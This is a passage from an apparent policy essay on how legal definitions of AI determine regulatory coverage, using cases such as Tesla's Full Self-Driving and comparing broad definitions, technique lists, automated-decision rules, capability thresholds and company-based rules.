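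The two descriptions can at least be compared. Under the EU AI Act, a claim in a provider's sales material can put a system in the high-risk class. California found Tesla's advertisements misleading but left the software in the driver-assistance class. That makes sense if the class is meant to reflect what a car can safely do, but it also lets a company advertise autonomy without taking on the reporting duties that apply to autonomous cars.

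False claims of using AI are easier to prosecute than attempts to avoid a definition of it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that the SEC is applying familiar fraud theories to a new kind of company. The SEC has to prove that a statement was misleading, which doesn't require a general definition of AI.

### How coverage drifts

A tool can acquire a new use while its legal class stays the same. Tesla sold FSD to car owners to help them drive, and in July 2025 began using it to carry paying passengers in California. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC at the end of October that it had completed over 40,000 rides, nearly all of them with FSD switched on at some point. Tesla chose to start the service, but nobody had to change the software or its label to keep those rides outside the reporting rules for autonomous cars. Private use has also changed. By August 2026, some owners were using FSD for 95%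 of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

The rules for autonomous vehicles can also change. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new regulations that, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, expand reporting on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. The difference between the two classes therefore grew without any change to FSD.

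Supplier updates are a second cause of drift. In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether FSD should fall under the rules for autonomous vehicles. Shekhawat and Kalia (2022) report that the DMV cited "recent software updates", along with videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. FSD stayed in its class, so this example shows the risk of drift more than drift itself. It also shows how much a regulator depends on the supplier. A year earlier, the DMV had asked how Tesla would know that an update had raised the software's level, and Tesla answered that its own testers would notice well before release.

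Definitions can drift when one text borrows from another. California's regulations refer to a particular version of SAE's standard on driving automation. Smith pointed out in December 2021 that later versions add a warning that "it is incorrect to classify" a feature as driver assistance simply because a driver has to supervise it during road tests. An engineer using the current standard and a lawyer using the older one could therefore classify the same test car differently. Coverage can also change when people read an unchanged definition differently, as when NASA began listing its research uses.

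Drift is hardest to document when people stop calling a technique AI because they have got used to it. Chess is probably the best example. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, and the match became one of the most famous events in the history of AI. Yet the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude a chess program that searches in much the same way.

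However, the Commission's reason, that such a program has not learned from data, would apply equally to a new one. The Commission also suggests that many years of use may count against calling something AI, which is better evidence that familiarity matters. California's Vehicle Code uses familiar names too. It lists adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and parking assistance among the systems that do not make a car autonomous, but only if they cannot drive the car without a human's active control or monitoring. If a carmaker improved its cruise control until it could drive the car alone, the car would count as autonomous even if the system kept its old name.

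## Would another way of drawing the line miss less?

Any boundary can shift over time or be gamed, but lawmakers might still do better with a different one. The main proposals are a broad definition of AI with duties that depend on risk, a list of techniques, rules for any automated decision, rules based on what a model can do, and rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

### A broad definition of AI

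People who write AI policy and people who build AI often mean different things by the term. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers whether particular technologies were AI. Of the researchers, 80% said automatic number plate readers were, and 74% said software that compares police booking photos was. Earlier research had found that city employees did not think of either as AI.

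The team also read 40 policy documents. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared machines with human thought or behaviour. Such definitions fit imagined future machines better than the licence-plate readers police already use. In a second survey, of 86 AI researchers, about two thirds preferred definitions based on reasoning correctly or achieving goals. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mostly through mailing lists, so the percentages are rough.

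Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The OECD added inference to the definition later. An official would find it hard to argue that a plate reader falls outside the 2019 wording. If duties depend on risk, a broad definition also puts little burden on the makers of harmless software.

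The main objection comes from Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which argues that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be precise, understandable and easy to apply, and survive technical change. Existing definitions of AI fail on coverage and precision. Many include harmless game-playing programs, while some exclude a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians, because it doesn't achieve its goals. Schuett therefore advises lawmakers to define a law's scope by the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause the risk, rather than by the term "AI".

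Defenders of broad definitions reply that courts handle vague terms all the time. Schuett answers that courts would then have to write the definition themselves, and theirs would have to meet the same requirements. The long dispute over logistic regression suggests this worry was justified.

Schuett approved of much of the Commission's 2021 proposal because it used the term "AI" as an "empty shell". The proposal's scope depended instead on two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses. The legislators later deleted the list of techniques, so borderline cases now have to be decided from the definition without it.

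### A list of techniques

The best argument for listing techniques is certainty. A lender knows whether its scorecard uses logistic regression, so under the 2021 annex, which covered general statistical procedures, it would have known whether the scorecard counted as AI.

But the same technique can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and developers can switch techniques. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from farming. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops also had commercially useful traits, and may be at least as risky as those made with recombinant DNA. A lender could similarly replace a fitted scorecard with a hand-made table that awards nearly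 the same points.

Schuett suggests combining criteria, for example in a rule for facial recognition used by police that relies on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). This would catch fewer harmless programs, but a system has to meet every criterion, so each one adds a way to escape. Veritone's Track would escape because it follows clothes instead of faces, and a face-matching program would escape if its developer trained it without labels.

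### Rules for any automated decision

Canada's federal government has tried a rule that depends much less on technology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) took effect in April 2019. It covered "any system, tool, or statistical model" used to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which proposed replacing the quoted phrase with "automated decision systems in production". Software that only supports a decision is also covered, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

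Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally target what a system is used for and what it does to people, because developers can't escape such a rule by changing techniques. This approach also suits the people affected, because the technique makes no difference to them. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, report a concern that a public register using the EU's definition of AI could leave out rule-based programs that decide who is eligible for a benefit.

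The difficulty is defining where a decision begins. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill also covered AI used in smaller choices that led to the final decision. An employer that advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. A rule that covered all software, not only AI, would reach even further.

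Canada limits this problem by regulating only administrative decisions within government. Lawmakers could also exclude software that plays a small part in a decision, but then they would face the same disputes about human involvement as New York and California. No rule of this kind covers a danger that arises without a decision about anyone, such as the theft of a powerful model.

### Rules based on a model's capability

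Wang and colleagues accept technical criteria as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules based on use are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its harms. The most powerful general-purpose models are the obvious candidates for such a rule.

Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead of training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that about 30 notable models will exceed California's compute threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, although lawmakers meant it to cover only a handful. The threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A capability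 test could catch such a model regardless of how its developer trained it.

However, nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it, and some dangers may appear during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous capability triggers the rules, developers have a reason not to look for one. Wang and colleagues add that benchmark scores are a poor guide to a model's behaviour in real use, because instructions and further training can change that behaviour considerably.

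Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, propose using compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities. Developers would know early whether they might be covered, and regulators could exempt harmless models. But o1-mini would probably have fallen below the compute threshold and never been tested.

### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They argue that many risks don't come from a single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm or to vet its staff, or it might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Regulators would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the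 duties would cover everything the company does with its models.

A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that so few developers spend this much that evasion would be obvious. The accounting would still be contentious. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide a substantial part of their work if the rules let them leave out discarded attempts.

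A more serious problem is that dangerous models may come from smaller firms. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter written before California passed that law, points out that a model does not become safer because a small company trained it. It also criticises the law's $500 million revenue test, because about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024 and most of them don't develop frontier models. A test based on AI spending would avoid covering those companies, but it could still miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They also leave out specialised systems, such as those processing insurance claims.

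Legislators have combined these tests. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only if both the company's revenue and the model's compute exceed a threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Michigan's House Bill 4668 requires a company to have spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Requiring both tests spares more companies the work of complying, but it also leaves more of them without oversight. In California, a company with a huge model but revenue below the threshold escapes most duties, and so does a high-revenue company whose models all fall just below the compute threshold. The law would cover both companies if meeting either test were enough.

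### Five cases under five rules

Suppose each rule applied to companies and public bodies alike, and they faced these cases:

- A welfare office refuses benefits to anyone who scores too low on a spreadsheet. An official chose the points.
- A bank refuses loans using a logistic regression whose inputs people chose.
- A caseworker pastes a claimant's file into her private chatbot account and follows its advice.
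- A supplier adds the "best match" column to the supermarket chain's personnel software.
- A large developer keeps a frontier model for its own researchers.

In the table, the broad definition is the OECD's from 2019, and the techniques are those listed in the Commission's 2021 annex. The capability rule covers only models that could help cause a catastrophe, and the company rule uses the $1 billion test. The last row shows whether the organisation using the system knows about it.

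| Rule | Benefits spreadsheet | Credit score | Private chatbot | Supplier's feature | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, duties by risk | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, but few duties |
| List of techniques | Probably not | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Any automated decision | Covered | Covered | Covered if support counts | Covered | Not covered |
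| Model's capability | Not covered | Not covered | Chatbot's developer at most | Not covered | Covered if dangerous |
| Company | Not covered | Not covered | Chatbot's developer at most | Usually not | Covered |
| Does the organisation know? | Yes | Yes | No | Often not | Yes |

The wording matters most for the spreadsheet and the credit score. Under the EU's definition instead of the OECD's, the spreadsheet would fall outside the rules, and whether they cover the credit score would be disputed.

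A rule for automated decisions and one for large developers would together cover all five cases in theory. They would still miss a dangerous model from a small firm. They might also miss Track, because searching video for a red coat is arguably not a decision about anyone.

No definition solves the caseworker's problem, because her employer doesn't know it has duties under several of these rules. A broad scope also doesn't ensure that organisations register their systems. The Dutch register isn't limited to AI, yet research cited by Peljto and colleagues found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

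The supplier's feature is also hidden, but here a rule based on what software does can help a little, because staff may notice a ranking without recognising it as AI. Canada's guide requires departments to reassess a system after significant modifications. That would cover an update like this one, but only if somebody notices it.

The unreleased model is different because its developer knows all about it, but people outside the company may not. A rule based on public impact would be a poor choice here. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the number of commercial users as one possible threshold, and an unreleased model has none. A rule that applies to the company could require regular reports on internal use, as California's does.

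### Treating doubtful cases as covered

Whatever definition lawmakers choose, they can decide how to treat unclear cases. US agencies already have to include doubtful uses in their inventories. The EU's compute threshold similarly creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut.

The drawback is extra paperwork for harmless systems. If an assessment takes one day and one doubtful system in 20 needs safeguards, an organisation spends 20 days on assessments for each system it catches. That seems reasonable for software that decides benefits, but not for sales forecasts. These numbers are invented, and the real rate probably varies a lot between fields.

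An exemption process can reduce this downside. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that lawmakers decide what evidence an exemption requires, who grants it and how long it lasts. US agencies decided for themselves that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. A temporary exemption that needed approval from outside the agency would be harder to get, but it would also take longer.

### Publishing exclusions and their reasons

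The EU's register of exempted systems and the published justifications for US safeguard waivers are limited versions of this idea. Peljto and colleagues cite a broader proposal, based on a survey of 34 registers in the EU, that public bodies should explain missing information instead of leaving fields blank.

A short reason would have helped in New York, where outsiders could not tell what a missing bias audit meant. Dutch research cited by Peljto and colleagues found that registering a system also made civil servants consider whether it was justified and what its legal basis was. But watchdogs found the published information of limited use, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

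The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of revealing sensitive methods. Publication also covers only exclusions that someone has consciously made, so the caseworker's chatbot would not appear.

### Sampling systems declared out of scope

Auditors can check whether excluded systems belong outside the rules, as the US Small Business Administration's inspector general did for one fraud-detection pilot. Auditing a random sample would reveal more, because it would show roughly how often managers misjudge their systems.

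The sample needn't be large. Suppose 20 of the 200 or so Californian state bodies that declared no high-risk systems had answered wrongly. Inspectors who thoroughly examined 20 bodies chosen at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. At three days per body, this would have taken 60 working days.

If the inspectors had found nothing wrong, they could have concluded only that errors were probably uncommon, not that every answer was right. They would also have had to look at what the software did, because a second questionnaire would have repeated the same misunderstanding. For private companies, an authority would first need a list of exclusions to sample from, which is another reason to require registration.

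### Scheduled review

Canada provides the best example of regular review. Its directive originally required a review every six months. In slides on the third review, the government noted that the directive did not cover automated decisions about federal employees and that the six-month timetable needed attention. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then extended the scope to hiring, performance management and security screening, and lengthened the interval between reviews to two years. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed covering organisations that the directive had excluded.

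The reviews therefore found real gaps, but six months was apparently too short an interval between them. Each review takes officials' time, and frequent changes make it harder for departments to plan. In the United States, Arnold and Bernardo also worry that an agency with the power to update a definition might lack the expertise to do so well, or might extend a law far beyond its original aim. They recommend a fixed timetable, enough staff and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause would prevent an agency from using a law on catastrophic risks to regulate ordinary chatbots.

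A two-year cycle suits a legal definition better than it suits an individual product, which may change much more often. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore requires departments to review their impact assessments both on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes.
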